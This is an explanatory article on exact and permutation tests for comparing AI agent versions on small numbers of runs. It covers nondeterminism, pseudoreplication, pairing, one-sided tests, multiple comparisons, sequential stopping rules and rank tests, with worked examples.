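# Exact tests for small samples of AI agent runs, and how to test for equivalence and noninferiority

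## Why agent comparisons rest on few runs, and what a test of them says

An exact statistical test calculates its result from the full set of possible outcomes, without approximation, so its error rate stays within a stated limit however small the sample is. Such tests are useful for evaluating AI agents because the samples are small. An AI agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets the model use tools and work on a task over many steps. When developers change the model, the instructions or the harness, they want to know whether the new version does better or worse than the old one, and they often have only about twenty attempts with each version.

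A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the start to the graded result. Some papers also use "run" for a pass through a whole benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks. "Benchmark pass" is a clearer name for that, since one pass may contain hundreds of runs. An arm is the set of all runs under one configuration, so a comparison of an old version with a new one has two arms.

### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

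A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so two runs should match.

In practice, repeated runs at temperature 0 often produce different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, given the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes many users' requests in batches, whose size varies with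 traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which sometimes changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers installed software that kept the order the same at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the output.

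An agent acts on what it has written, so one different token can change the whole course of its work, whereas in a chat answer it may change only a phrase. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model at temperature 0 on a repair to the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens and differed at the 94th, where one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. The second looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

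Bjarnason and his co-authors collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, by running each of twelve configurations through the full benchmark ten times. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied far more than these overall scores. One configuration solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Five attempts would therefore give both successes and failures on about 37% of tasks.

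The infrastructure used to run a model also adds variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports running one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processor limits. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits, and removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they did not measure this. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, which is a further problem for outside evaluators.

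Differences between agents can be smaller than the variation between identical runs of one agent. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their quality measure, and the averages of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of one another. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

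### What forty runs cost

Cost is usually the obstacle to doing more runs. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 a run. At that rate, comparing two agents with twenty runs each would cost about $74. But costs vary widely between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka projected costs of $0.08 and $1.86 a run for two agents doing the same job on the same model, so forty runs would cost about $3 with one agent and $74 with the other.

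Long tasks are expensive and slow to repeat. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems and allowed each attempt $300 and 72 hours of working time. Forty attempts that used up both allowances would cost $12,000 and take 120 days if they ran one after another. Epoch gave each model one attempt per problem. It then made extra attempts with the strongest model, using larger budgets and varying setups, and the total bill passed $220,000. Even so, most problems got between two and five attempts. The model solved one problem in six out of six attempts, another in two out of four, and two more in one out of three each.

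Twenty runs per arm cost only $74 for one comparison on one task, but the expense grows with the number of tasks and versions. At the same average price, twenty runs per arm cost about $3,700 on 50 tasks and about $37,000 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and every further version that the team wants to try needs another arm. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) evaluate agents that probe computer systems for security holes, and they expect realistic studies to have few repetitions because of the expense. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* similarly complains that repeated runs multiply the expense. The design in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), for example, also uses twenty runs of the agent on each unmodified task.

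### The terms of a test, on one example

In an invented example, a developer runs an old and a new version of an agent on the same task, twenty times each. The old version succeeds in 9 runs (45%) and the new one in 15 (75%).

The null hypothesis is that the change of version has no effect on the results. To see how well the data fit it, the developer could write the forty results on cards, 24 successes and 16 failures, then shuffle the cards and deal them into two piles of twenty, one for each version. If the null hypothesis is true, every possible deal is as probable as the one that occurred. (This requires exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis, swapping the arm labels leaves the joint distribution of the results unchanged.) There are about 138 billion possible deals. The new version's pile holds 15 or more successes in 5.27% of them and 9 or fewer, which is equally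 lopsided in the other direction, in another 5.27%.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one the developer observed. A two-sided test counts extreme results in either direction and gives a p-value of 0.105. A one-sided test counts only those in a direction the developer chose in advance. If that direction was "the new version is better", the p-value is 0.053. Neither figure is the probability that the two versions are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are.

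The significance level is the p-value threshold that the developer sets before the runs start, usually 0.05. A p-value at or below it counts as a detected difference, so the developer has not detected one here, despite the 30-point gap. The significance level is meant to cap the false-positive rate, which is how often a test detects a difference when the null hypothesis is true.

Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. Suppose the true success rates are 45% and 75%. If the developer repeated the experiment many times, the two-sided card-dealing test would detect this 30-point improvement in only about 38% of the repetitions. With the same number of runs, it would detect smaller improvements even less often.

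A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. For 9 and 15 successes, an interval that combines a Wilson score interval for each arm (a standard method for proportions) runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 54 points. This range is much more informative than the p-value, and its width shows how imprecise an estimate from forty runs is.

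### "Exact" and "non-parametric"

People often use "exact" and "non-parametric" together, but the words describe different properties of a test. An exact test calculates its p-value from the full probability distribution of the possible outcomes, as in the card deals, so its false-positive rate stays at or below the stated level at any sample size, provided the test's assumptions hold. A non-parametric test does not require the scores to follow a particular family of distributions, such as the bell-shaped normal distributions.

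A test can be exact or non-parametric without being both. Student's t-test is parametric because it assumes that the scores in both arms follow normal distributions with equal spread, and it is exact when that assumption holds. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed data, is non-parametric but only approximate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations with known true success rates and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Reassigning the arm labels, as in the example, gives a test that is both exact and non-parametric, which is why it suits agent runs well.

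### Where the normal curve fails

Most textbook formulas for error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a normal curve more closely as their number grows. Twenty results are often too few for that approximation to be accurate. For 9 and 15 successes out of 20, the usual formula divides the 30-point gap by a standard error of 14.7 points, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.042. Based on that p-value, the developer would announce an improvement that the exact test does not support.

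If both versions have a true success rate of 50%, the normal-curve formula still detects a difference in about 8% of experiments, well above the 5% that the developer meant to allow. The exact test does so in only about 2%. This is within the limit, but being so far below it gives the test lower power. Bowyer and his co-authors raise the same objection to the exact interval for a single proportion, which they find wider than necessary, and they prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A good approximation may therefore be better for a rough picture of the uncertainty, and the case for exactness is strongest when somebody will act on a claimed difference.

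Normal-curve intervals are even less reliable when success rates are near 0% or 100%. If an agent succeeds in all twenty runs, the normal-curve interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty, while an exact 95% interval runs from 83% to 100%. With 19 successes, the normal-curve interval extends to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with twenty questions. They expect problems with larger samples too. In their simulations with 100 data points, nominal 95% intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time.

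Graded scores bring a different problem, because agent runs tend to split into complete successes and early failures. An agent that takes a wrong turn can get stuck in a loop and score almost nothing. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which studies methods for improving agents automatically, found that for many methods the scores from independent repetitions had several peaks. Suppose 95% of an agent's runs score about 95 points and the other 5% fail early and score 5. The true average is 90.5, but the chance that twenty runs include no early failure is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. In those samples every score is close to 95, so the standard deviation is tiny and the normal-curve interval is too narrow to include the true average. A 95% interval, which should miss the true average 5% of the time, therefore misses it more than a third of the time.

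Welch's t-test, which Conde and colleagues recommend for comparing two agents on few runs, has the same weakness. It allows the two agents' scores to differ in spread but assumes that their averages are roughly normally distributed. This assumption may do little harm when a score adds up many separate findings and runs rarely collapse.

### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

Researchers call an experiment sensitive when it is likely to pick up a real difference. This is the comparison's power, which depends on the number of runs, the size of the difference and the choice of test. In medicine and machine learning, sensitivity means the share of real cases that a detector finds, which computer scientists also call recall. If a system contains ten known vulnerabilities and a security agent finds seven, the agent's detection sensitivity is 70%. The figure depends on the list of known vulnerabilities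 being complete, and Conde and colleagues warn that for realistic targets it often is not.

An agent can find nearly every flaw while a comparison of two versions of it has hardly any power, because each version ran only a handful of times. Confusing the agent's sensitivity with the comparison's power does the most harm when a team changes an agent for some other benefit, such as fewer false alarms or lower cost. The change may reduce sensitivity, so that the agent misses flaws it used to find. A comparison with low power will probably fail to detect that loss, and a report that "sensitivity was unaffected" will then be based on an experiment too weak to detect the loss reliably.

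### Two questions

A team comparing two versions of an agent can ask whether they differ, or whether any difference is small enough to accept. The second question requires the team to set a margin, the largest loss it would tolerate, before it sees the data. The same runs can lead to opposite answers. If the old version succeeds 9 times and the new one 15, the team has not detected a difference, but the interval nearly rules out that the new version is worse, so a team that had set a margin of 10 percentage points could accept it. If each version succeeds 12 times, the p-value is 1, but the interval runs from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 28, so the team cannot rule out that the new version fails far more often.

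## Decisions to make before the runs start

How the developer plans and schedules the runs mostly determines whether the assumptions of an exact test hold. If the old version ran on a quiet server and the new one on a busy server, no calculation can separate the effect of the change from that of the load. The developer also needs to fix the direction of the test, the outcomes and the number of runs in advance, because choosing any of them after seeing the results raises the false-positive rate.

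### What counts as one independent result

Twenty runs per arm could mean one run on each of twenty tasks, twenty runs on a single task, or five runs on each of four tasks. Running one task twenty times shows how the two versions compare on that task but gives no evidence about any other. Twenty different tasks can support a claim about tasks in general, to the extent that they resemble a random sample, but with one run per version on each task, the developer cannot tell whether a difference on a particular task is real or due to chance. Five runs on each of four tasks measure performance on those tasks fairly well, but four is a very small sample of the tasks the agent might face.

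Suppose that, in the four-task design, the old version always fails two tasks that the new version always solves. Both versions always fail the third task and always solve the fourth. The old version then succeeds in 5 of 20 runs and the new one in 15 of 20. Shuffling all forty results together gives a two-sided p-value of 0.004, which is wrong for either claim the developer might make:

- For a claim about new tasks, there are only four results, two improvements and two ties. If the versions were equally good, two changed tasks would move in the same direction half of the time, so the p-value is 0.5.
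- For a claim about these four tasks only, the developer should shuffle the labels within each task. Just 2 of the 63,504 possible deals separate the runs this cleanly, so the p-value is about 0.00003.

Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated runs as independent units. The usual measure of the resulting error is the design effect, 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where R is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of the variation in single results that comes from differences between tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated ρ for 16 models on 99 programming problems with five runs each. The median was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4, so for a claim about new problems, an interval based on pooled runs should be about twice as wide. For a claim about the same 99 problems, the pooled interval was about twice as wide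 as necessary. With correct intervals for new problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard.

At that value of ρ, five runs on each of four tasks give about as much information as single runs on five tasks. ρ may be lower for agents, since Zhou and colleagues tested single answers at a low temperature, and about 80% of their problems had the same result in all five runs. Even so, a developer who wants to make a general claim from twenty runs should normally spread them over twenty tasks. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. Repeats become worthwhile when a new task with a reliable grader costs more than a few runs. Two or three runs per task are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the agent.

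The independent unit can also be larger than a task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a kit for evaluating small coding agents and releases the results of more than 9,600 runs. On 128 tasks from 19 software repositories, one modified agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs and the unmodified baseline in 97. The lead of 21 runs is 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, so the two agents very probably differ on these tasks. But the question was whether the gain would carry over to other repositories, and tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together. With the repository as the unit, the one-sided p-value was 0.0405, above the limit of 0.025 that Nguyen had set in advance.

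### Running the arms side by side

The card-dealing test assumes that the runs are exchangeable, and a poor schedule can break that assumption. Suppose a developer runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and the provider replaces the model overnight without notice. The replacement affects all twenty Tuesday runs and none of the Monday runs. The test may then detect a real difference between the days, which the developer will wrongly attribute to the new version. More runs on the same schedule would make this mistake more likely.

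Randomising the order of the runs protects the test if the server slows down or the model changes halfway through. If a random draw decides which version runs in each time slot, and the change being tested has no effect, the result in a slot does not depend on which version ran there. Every assignment of versions to slots is then as probable as the one that occurred. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the same advice for computer experiments in general. It also recommends blocking, which means running both versions under each set of conditions (the same machine, day and task) and comparing them within it.

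With twenty runs per arm, a simple plan is to form twenty pairs. For each pair, the developer runs both versions on the same task, one straight after the other, and tosses a coin for the order. The analysis must then swap version labels only within pairs, to match how the runs were assigned. Each run also needs a fresh environment, because files or cached answers left by one run could change the next.

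Pairing on the task matters most when tasks vary a lot. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), the spread in cost between software tasks was about ten times the standard error of the paired difference between arms, and pairing made several non-significant comparisons significant. Sharing a random seed between the arms is a weaker form of pairing. The seed may not control the server or the environment, and *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) points out that two runs with the same seed may not follow similar paths.

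Starting both arms at the same time helps, but it gives less protection than randomised pairs. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of when models refuse requests that include images, the two arms in each of the 127 pairs started within the same second, but their running times overlapped by a median of only 77%. A change at the provider could still have affected one arm more than the other, so the study ran a randomised, interleaved version as a control.

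#### What interleaving achieved in practice

Nguyen tested whether four differences between a local setup and a competition's official setup changed an agent's success rate on 231 coding tasks. The agent used a small version of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. The experiment had five arms, one for the official setup and one for each difference, and every arm ran four times on every task, for 4,620 runs in total. Nguyen interleaved the arms by running all five back to back for each task and repeat, in an order that varied systematically.

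Running all five arms throughout the experiment kept any disturbance from falling on one arm alone. About an hour in, another program took up part of the graphics chip's memory, and technical failures later stopped the experiment three times. For each task, Nguyen took the number of the four repeats that each other arm solved and subtracted the number that the official setup solved. Under the null hypothesis, each task's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so an exact test compares the observed total with the totals from every possible combination of signs. None of the four arms differed detectably from the official setup. The largest estimated difference was a loss of 2.1 percentage points when the model could not see its earlier reasoning.

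Earlier experiments in the same record show the problem with comparing agents run in separate sessions. One agent solved 20 of 30 tasks, and a later design with the same coding component solved 16 of the 30 in another session. Nguyen could not say whether the design or the session caused the difference. An unchanged agent solved 6 of 10 tasks on one machine and 3 on another.

Large samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. The unmodified baseline ran on the same 128 tasks in two sessions of 512 runs each. It succeeded in 103 runs in the first session and 97 in the second, a drop of 1.17 percentage points. The modified agent with 118 successes ran in the same queue as the second session and led the baseline by 4.1 points. Its lead would have been 2.9 points against the stored results from the first session. AI agents wrote the code and analysis for this work with a human owner's approval,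 but the run-level results are public, so others can check the counts.

#### Shared wording

Runs can also share a cause that scheduling can't remove. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies surveys in which a language model plays many shoppers and says whether each would buy a product. Because models react to wording, the surveys present each message in several paraphrases. Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of one message about sneakers into two groups and compared the groups as if they were different messages. Since both groups described the same product, every detected difference was a false positive.

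Two standard tests for paired data, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, treat the shoppers as independent. The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each message, and the signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. With 50 shoppers and a significance level of 5%, the sign test detected a difference in 31 to 72% of samples, depending on the model and the design. That range excludes one of the ten models, which always answered yes and so never produced a difference. The signed-rank test's false positive rate was also badly inflated. A paraphrase that makes one shopper keener tends to make the others keener too, so 50 shoppers who read the same five paraphrases do not give 50 independent results. A test that swaps the labels of whole paraphrases kept the false positive rate between 2 and 8%.

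A developer who varies the wording of a task should give both arms the same wordings, so that the effects of wording can cancel in the difference between the arms. The paper's formal model, as written, gives both messages the same paraphrase effects, which would cancel. They did not cancel in the data because the two groups contained different paraphrases. Sharing wordings is impossible if the change under test is a new instruction. In that case, twenty runs with one wording support a claim about that wording, but a claim about the idea behind the instruction needs several wordings, each counted as one unit. Helm and Priebe found that extra paraphrases added far more power than extra answers. For one model, 5 paraphrases with 20 answers each detected a real preference 49% of the time, and 20 paraphrases with 5 answers each detected it every time. Their surveys used one-word answers, so the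 size of the problem may be different for agents.

### One direction or both

A one-sided test is legitimate when the developer names the direction in advance and would act the same way on "worse" as on "no difference". For example, a team might plan to keep the old version unless the new one proves better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses an exact one-sided test in this way for agents that modify themselves. The test counts the tasks that only the modified agent solves and those that only the current agent solves. The paper proves that the false-positive rate stays within the limit even if the modified agent is worse, provided the tasks are independent.

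A developer who chooses a one-sided test gives up any claim in the other direction. In the earlier example, 9 successes for the old version and 15 for the new gave a one-sided p-value of 0.053. If the results had been reversed, the same test for improvement would have given 0.99, and the developer could not have used it to report a detected loss. A one-sided test for improvement is therefore a poor choice when the developer is worried that the new version misses flaws the old one found.

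The developer should choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the results. A developer who sees which version is ahead and then tests only that direction at the 5% level can get a false positive in either direction, so the false-positive rate can be as high as 10%. The mistake can also occur in the software. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) reports that an archive's documentation specified two-sided tests for one set of comparisons, but its script printed one-sided p-values. The paper corrects the p-values, and in this case the main conclusion still held.

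When the arms are equal in size, the one-sided p-value for an improvement is half the two-sided one, so a two-sided test at 5% and a one-sided test at 2.5% require equally strong evidence. Using one of these as the default makes results comparable and removes the temptation to halve a p-value by relabelling the test. A one-sided test at 5% is still valid if the developer commits to it in advance. It has more power, which is valuable with twenty runs, but it lets through twice as many useless changes. The modified agent in Nguyen had a one-sided p-value of 0.0405, so it would have passed at 5% and failed at 2.5%. Either level is defensible, and the verdict was credible because the rule was set before the runs.

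### Whether the design can reach significance at all

An exact p-value cannot be smaller than one divided by the number of possible arrangements, because the observed arrangement always counts among the extreme ones. For example, six results can be split between an old and a new version, three each, in 20 ways. Even if all three runs of the new version beat all three of the old, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, and a two-sided test cannot reach 5%.

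| Design | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 runs against 4 | 70 | 1/70 = 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 runs against 5 | 252 | 1/252 = 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 3 pairs | 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 10 pairs | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 20 pairs | 1,048,576 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

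The smallest p-value an exact test can give is higher for pairs than for separate groups of the same size, because labels can swap only within a pair. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) derives a two-sided minimum of 2/2^F for F pairs, so a 5% test needs at least six pairs. In *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had only four or five runs per method on one benchmark. They calculated that no result there could be significant, so they did not run a significance test on it. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), all three pairs of trained models favoured the same method, but the two-sided p-value was still 0.25.

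*GraphNetz* (2026), which presents a toolkit for comparing neural networks, notes that a t-test has no such minimum p-value. If five pairs show nearly the same difference, a t-test can produce a tiny p-value, but only because it assumes normality, which five results cannot confirm. Estimating an exact p-value from random label swaps can also hide the minimum, because the estimate can fall below the true value. Helm and Priebe draw sign patterns at random and report detections at the 5% level with five paraphrases, although counting all 32 patterns can never give a p-value below 0.0625.

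For success-or-failure results, the total number of pairs is misleading because only decisive pairs, in which exactly one version succeeds, show which version did better. In one of Nguyen's comparisons on 30 tasks, one agent solved three tasks that the other failed, and the reverse never happened. The two-sided p-value was 0.25, the lowest possible with three decisive pairs. When Nguyen compared five configurations with a reference agent on 70 tasks, each comparison had between 10 and 13 decisive pairs. At that rate, twenty pairs would include three or four decisive ones on average, too few for significance at the 5% level even if they all favoured the same version.

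Before starting, a developer should estimate how often the two versions will disagree. Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves add nothing to the comparison. In the 231-task experiment, every arm failed 135 tasks in all twenty runs and solved 13 in all twenty, so all the differences came from the other 83. A developer can reasonably use earlier runs to choose tasks of medium difficulty, as long as the conclusion is limited to such tasks. It is not reasonable to choose them from the results of the comparison itself. In Nguyen's simulations, dropping the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes let a change with no real effect pass the evaluation 32% of the time on a small set of tasks and 41% on a larger one, even though the rule's p-value limit was 2.5%.

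### Several outcomes

Developers often want to compare success rate, cost, false alarms and missed flaws in the same experiment. If a change affects none of the four and the tests are independent, testing each at 5% gives an 18.5% chance of at least one false detection. Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5%, however the outcomes are related. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. An adjusted value can never be lower than the one before it, and values above 1 count as 1. Nguyen's four comparisons with the official setup work out as follows:

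| Difference from the official setup | p-value | Multiply by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning removed | 0.1102 | 4 | 0.441 |
| Different chat template | 0.5604 | 3 | 1 |
| Different label on tool results | 0.8652 | 2 | 1 |
| No summaries of long histories | 0.9253 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplication alone would give 0.9253 for the last value, but Holm's method raises it to 1 to match the one above it. Holm's method is never stricter than the better-known Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. With p-values of 0.010, 0.016, 0.30 and 0.60, Holm's method adjusts the second to 0.048 and Bonferroni adjusts it to 0.064, so Holm's method detects two differences and Bonferroni detects only one.

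When each comparison has only a few pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) defines a family of 24 comparisons with seven matched pairs each. The smallest two-sided p-value that seven pairs can give is about 0.016, so a Holm correction across all 24 comparisons would leave every adjusted p-value at 0.375 or above.

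A developer can avoid the correction by naming one primary outcome in advance and treating the others as descriptive. The correction is also unnecessary if the developer will accept the change only when it passes every test, because adding a requirement can only make a false acceptance rarer. Nguyen's rule was to accept a modified agent only if the gain was large enough and statistically significant, several repositories benefited, and running time rose by no more than a fifth.

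Picking the best of several variants needs the same caution as testing several outcomes. Nguyen tested variants of the baseline in three rounds and chose the leader each time. The leaders beat the baseline by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points, but on new tasks the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.1 points. Nguyen estimates that if five variants were all identical to the baseline, the best of them would still lead it by 2.4 points on average in a trial of that size. A developer who chooses a winner this way needs fresh runs to test it, preferably on new tasks.

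### When to stop

A 5% test limits the false positive rate to 5% when the developer tests the data once, at a point fixed in advance. Each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck, and a developer who stops at the first significant result never sees the later runs that might have reversed it. If twenty runs per arm give a p-value of 0.053, adding a few more runs and testing again can raise the false positive rate above 5%.

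When two versions are equally good, each is equally likely to win a decisive pair. An exact two-sided sign test run once, after twenty decisive pairs, then gives a false positive in 4.1% of experiments. If the developer runs the test after every decisive pair and stops as soon as p is 0.05 or lower, with a maximum of twenty pairs, the rate rises to 10.7%. With no maximum, a false positive eventually becomes certain.

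Group-sequential tests allow a few looks at planned points, each with a stricter threshold, so that the total false-positive rate stays within the limit. The simplest version divides the 5% limit between the looks. A developer might plan to stop after ten decisive pairs if p is at most 0.005, and otherwise continue to twenty and require p to be at most 0.045. The early look then needs a result of 10 to 0, and the final one needs 15 to 5. The final look would need 15 to 5 even without the early look, because exact p-values move in steps and none of the possible values for twenty pairs falls between 0.045 and 0.05. With other numbers of pairs, adding an early look may reduce power.

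Anytime-valid tests let the developer check the results after every run and stop at any time. One such test works like a series of bets. The developer starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time the new version wins a decisive pair, and halves it each time the new version loses one. If the versions are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore claim an improvement, at a one-sided level of 5%, as soon as the stake reaches 20.

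This flexibility reduces power. The stake passes 20 only after eight straight wins, when it reaches 25.6, while a one-sided sign test planned for five decisive pairs needs only five. After 15 wins and 5 losses the stake is 13.7, and the developer has no significant result unless it passed 20 earlier. A sign test planned for twenty decisive pairs would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.021 on the same results. With only about twenty runs per arm, a fixed number of runs or a single planned early look is usually the better choice. Anytime-valid tests are more useful when runs keep arriving, as in routine monitoring.

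The plan also needs a rule for runs that crash or hit a time limit, since deciding case by case would also let the experimenter influence the result. In the 231-task experiment, Nguyen repeated each of the 24 interrupted runs once and counted runs that reached the agent's five-minute limit without a solution as failures. The arm without its earlier reasoning hit the limit far more often than the official setup, so treating those runs as missing would have reduced its estimated loss from 2.1 to 1.3 points.

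## Testing scores: permutation and rank tests

The card-dealing test also works when the results are scores, running times, costs or counts of vulnerabilities found. Statisticians call it a permutation test.

Suppose a developer runs a new and an old version of an agent four times each on one task. The new version takes 3, 5, 6 and 9 minutes, and the old one takes 7, 8, 10 and 12. The test then goes as follows:

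1. Choose a statistic, which is a single number that summarises the gap between the arms. Here it is the sum of the new version's ranks when all eight times are sorted from shortest to longest.
2. Calculate the statistic for the real labels. The new version has ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12.
3. List every possible relabelling of the runs. There are 70 ways to give four of the eight runs the label "new".
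4. Count the relabellings with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one, and divide by the total.

Only four of the 70 relabellings have a rank sum of 12 or lower:

| Ranks labelled "new" | Rank sum |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 (the real labels) | 12 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 |

The one-sided p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057. Four other relabellings are at least as extreme in the other direction, with rank sums of 24 or higher, so the two-sided p-value is 8/70, or 0.114.

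The developer could instead have compared average times, which were 5.75 minutes for the new version and 9.25 for the old one. Four of the 70 relabellings give a difference in averages at least as favourable to the new version as the observed one, so the p-value is the same here. With other data the two statistics can give very different p-values, so the developer should choose one before the runs start.

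### The Mann–Whitney test

A rank sum of 12 is hard to interpret on its own, so the Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, converts it into a number called U. The developer pairs each new run with each old run, which makes 16 pairs, and counts the pairs in which the new run took longer. The new version's 9-minute run took longer than the old version's 7-minute and 8-minute runs, and no other new run took longer than an old one, so U is 2.

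U can be computed from the rank sum. A run's rank is one plus the number of runs below it in either arm. If the four new runs were ranked only among themselves, their ranks would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 10. Each old run below a new run adds 1 to that new run's rank, so U = 12 − 10 = 2. For an arm of n runs with rank sum R, the formula is U = R − n(n + 1)/2.

Dividing U by the number of pairings estimates the chance that a randomly chosen run from one arm has a higher value than a randomly chosen run from the other. In the example, the new version took longer in 2 of 16 pairings and was faster in the other 14, so its estimated chance of being faster is 87.5%. The 16 pairings reuse the same eight runs, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent comparisons would be. The correct one-sided p-value is 0.057, whereas the probability of 14 or more heads in 16 independent coin tosses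 is only 0.002.

With twenty runs per arm there are 400 pairings. U averages 200 if the versions are equally good, and if there are no ties, these are the results that a test at the 5% level requires:

| Test | Losing arm's U, at most | Winning arm's share of pairings, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 127 of 400 | 68.25% |
| One-sided | 138 of 400 | 65.5% |

If both arms followed normal distributions with the same spread, these shares would correspond to gaps of about 0.67 and 0.56 standard deviations. The developer must observe gaps at least this large. If the true gap equaled the threshold, the observed gap would fall below it by chance in about half of all experiments.

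### Counting 138 billion splits

With twenty runs per arm, a computer can find the exact p-value by building up the count from the counts for smaller experiments, without listing all 137,846,528,820 splits.

Let N(i, j, u) be the number of ways to label i new and j old runs so that U equals u. If the run with the highest value is new, it beats all j old runs, and the remaining i − 1 new runs must supply the other u − j wins. If the highest run is old, it adds nothing to U, and the remaining runs must supply all u wins. Therefore

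N(i, j, u) = N(i − 1, j, u − j) + N(i, j − 1, u).

When one arm is empty, U can only be 0, and there is one way to get it. Starting from that case, a program needs only about 44,500 small sums to count the ways to get each value of U with twenty runs per arm.

A similar method works for average scores if the scores are whole numbers. The program goes through the runs one at a time and updates its count of the ways to choose k runs with a total score of s, for each k and s. For forty runs scored from 0 to 100, this takes fewer than two million additions.

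For statistics without such a shortcut, the program draws random splits. If b of m random splits are at least as extreme as the real one, the correct p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Many programs report b/m instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why that is wrong in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. A test that uses b/m at the 5% level then has a false-positive rate of 9.5% with 20 random splits and 5.1% with 1,000. Adding 1 to b and m counts the real labelling as one of the draws and keeps the rate at or below 5%.

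With 1,000 splits, the error is tiny for a single test but can produce many false positives across a large set of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random permutations. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 tests will give a p-value of exactly zero under the b/m formula. Corrections for multiple testing cannot remove these false positives, because they multiply the p-values, and any multiple of zero is zero.

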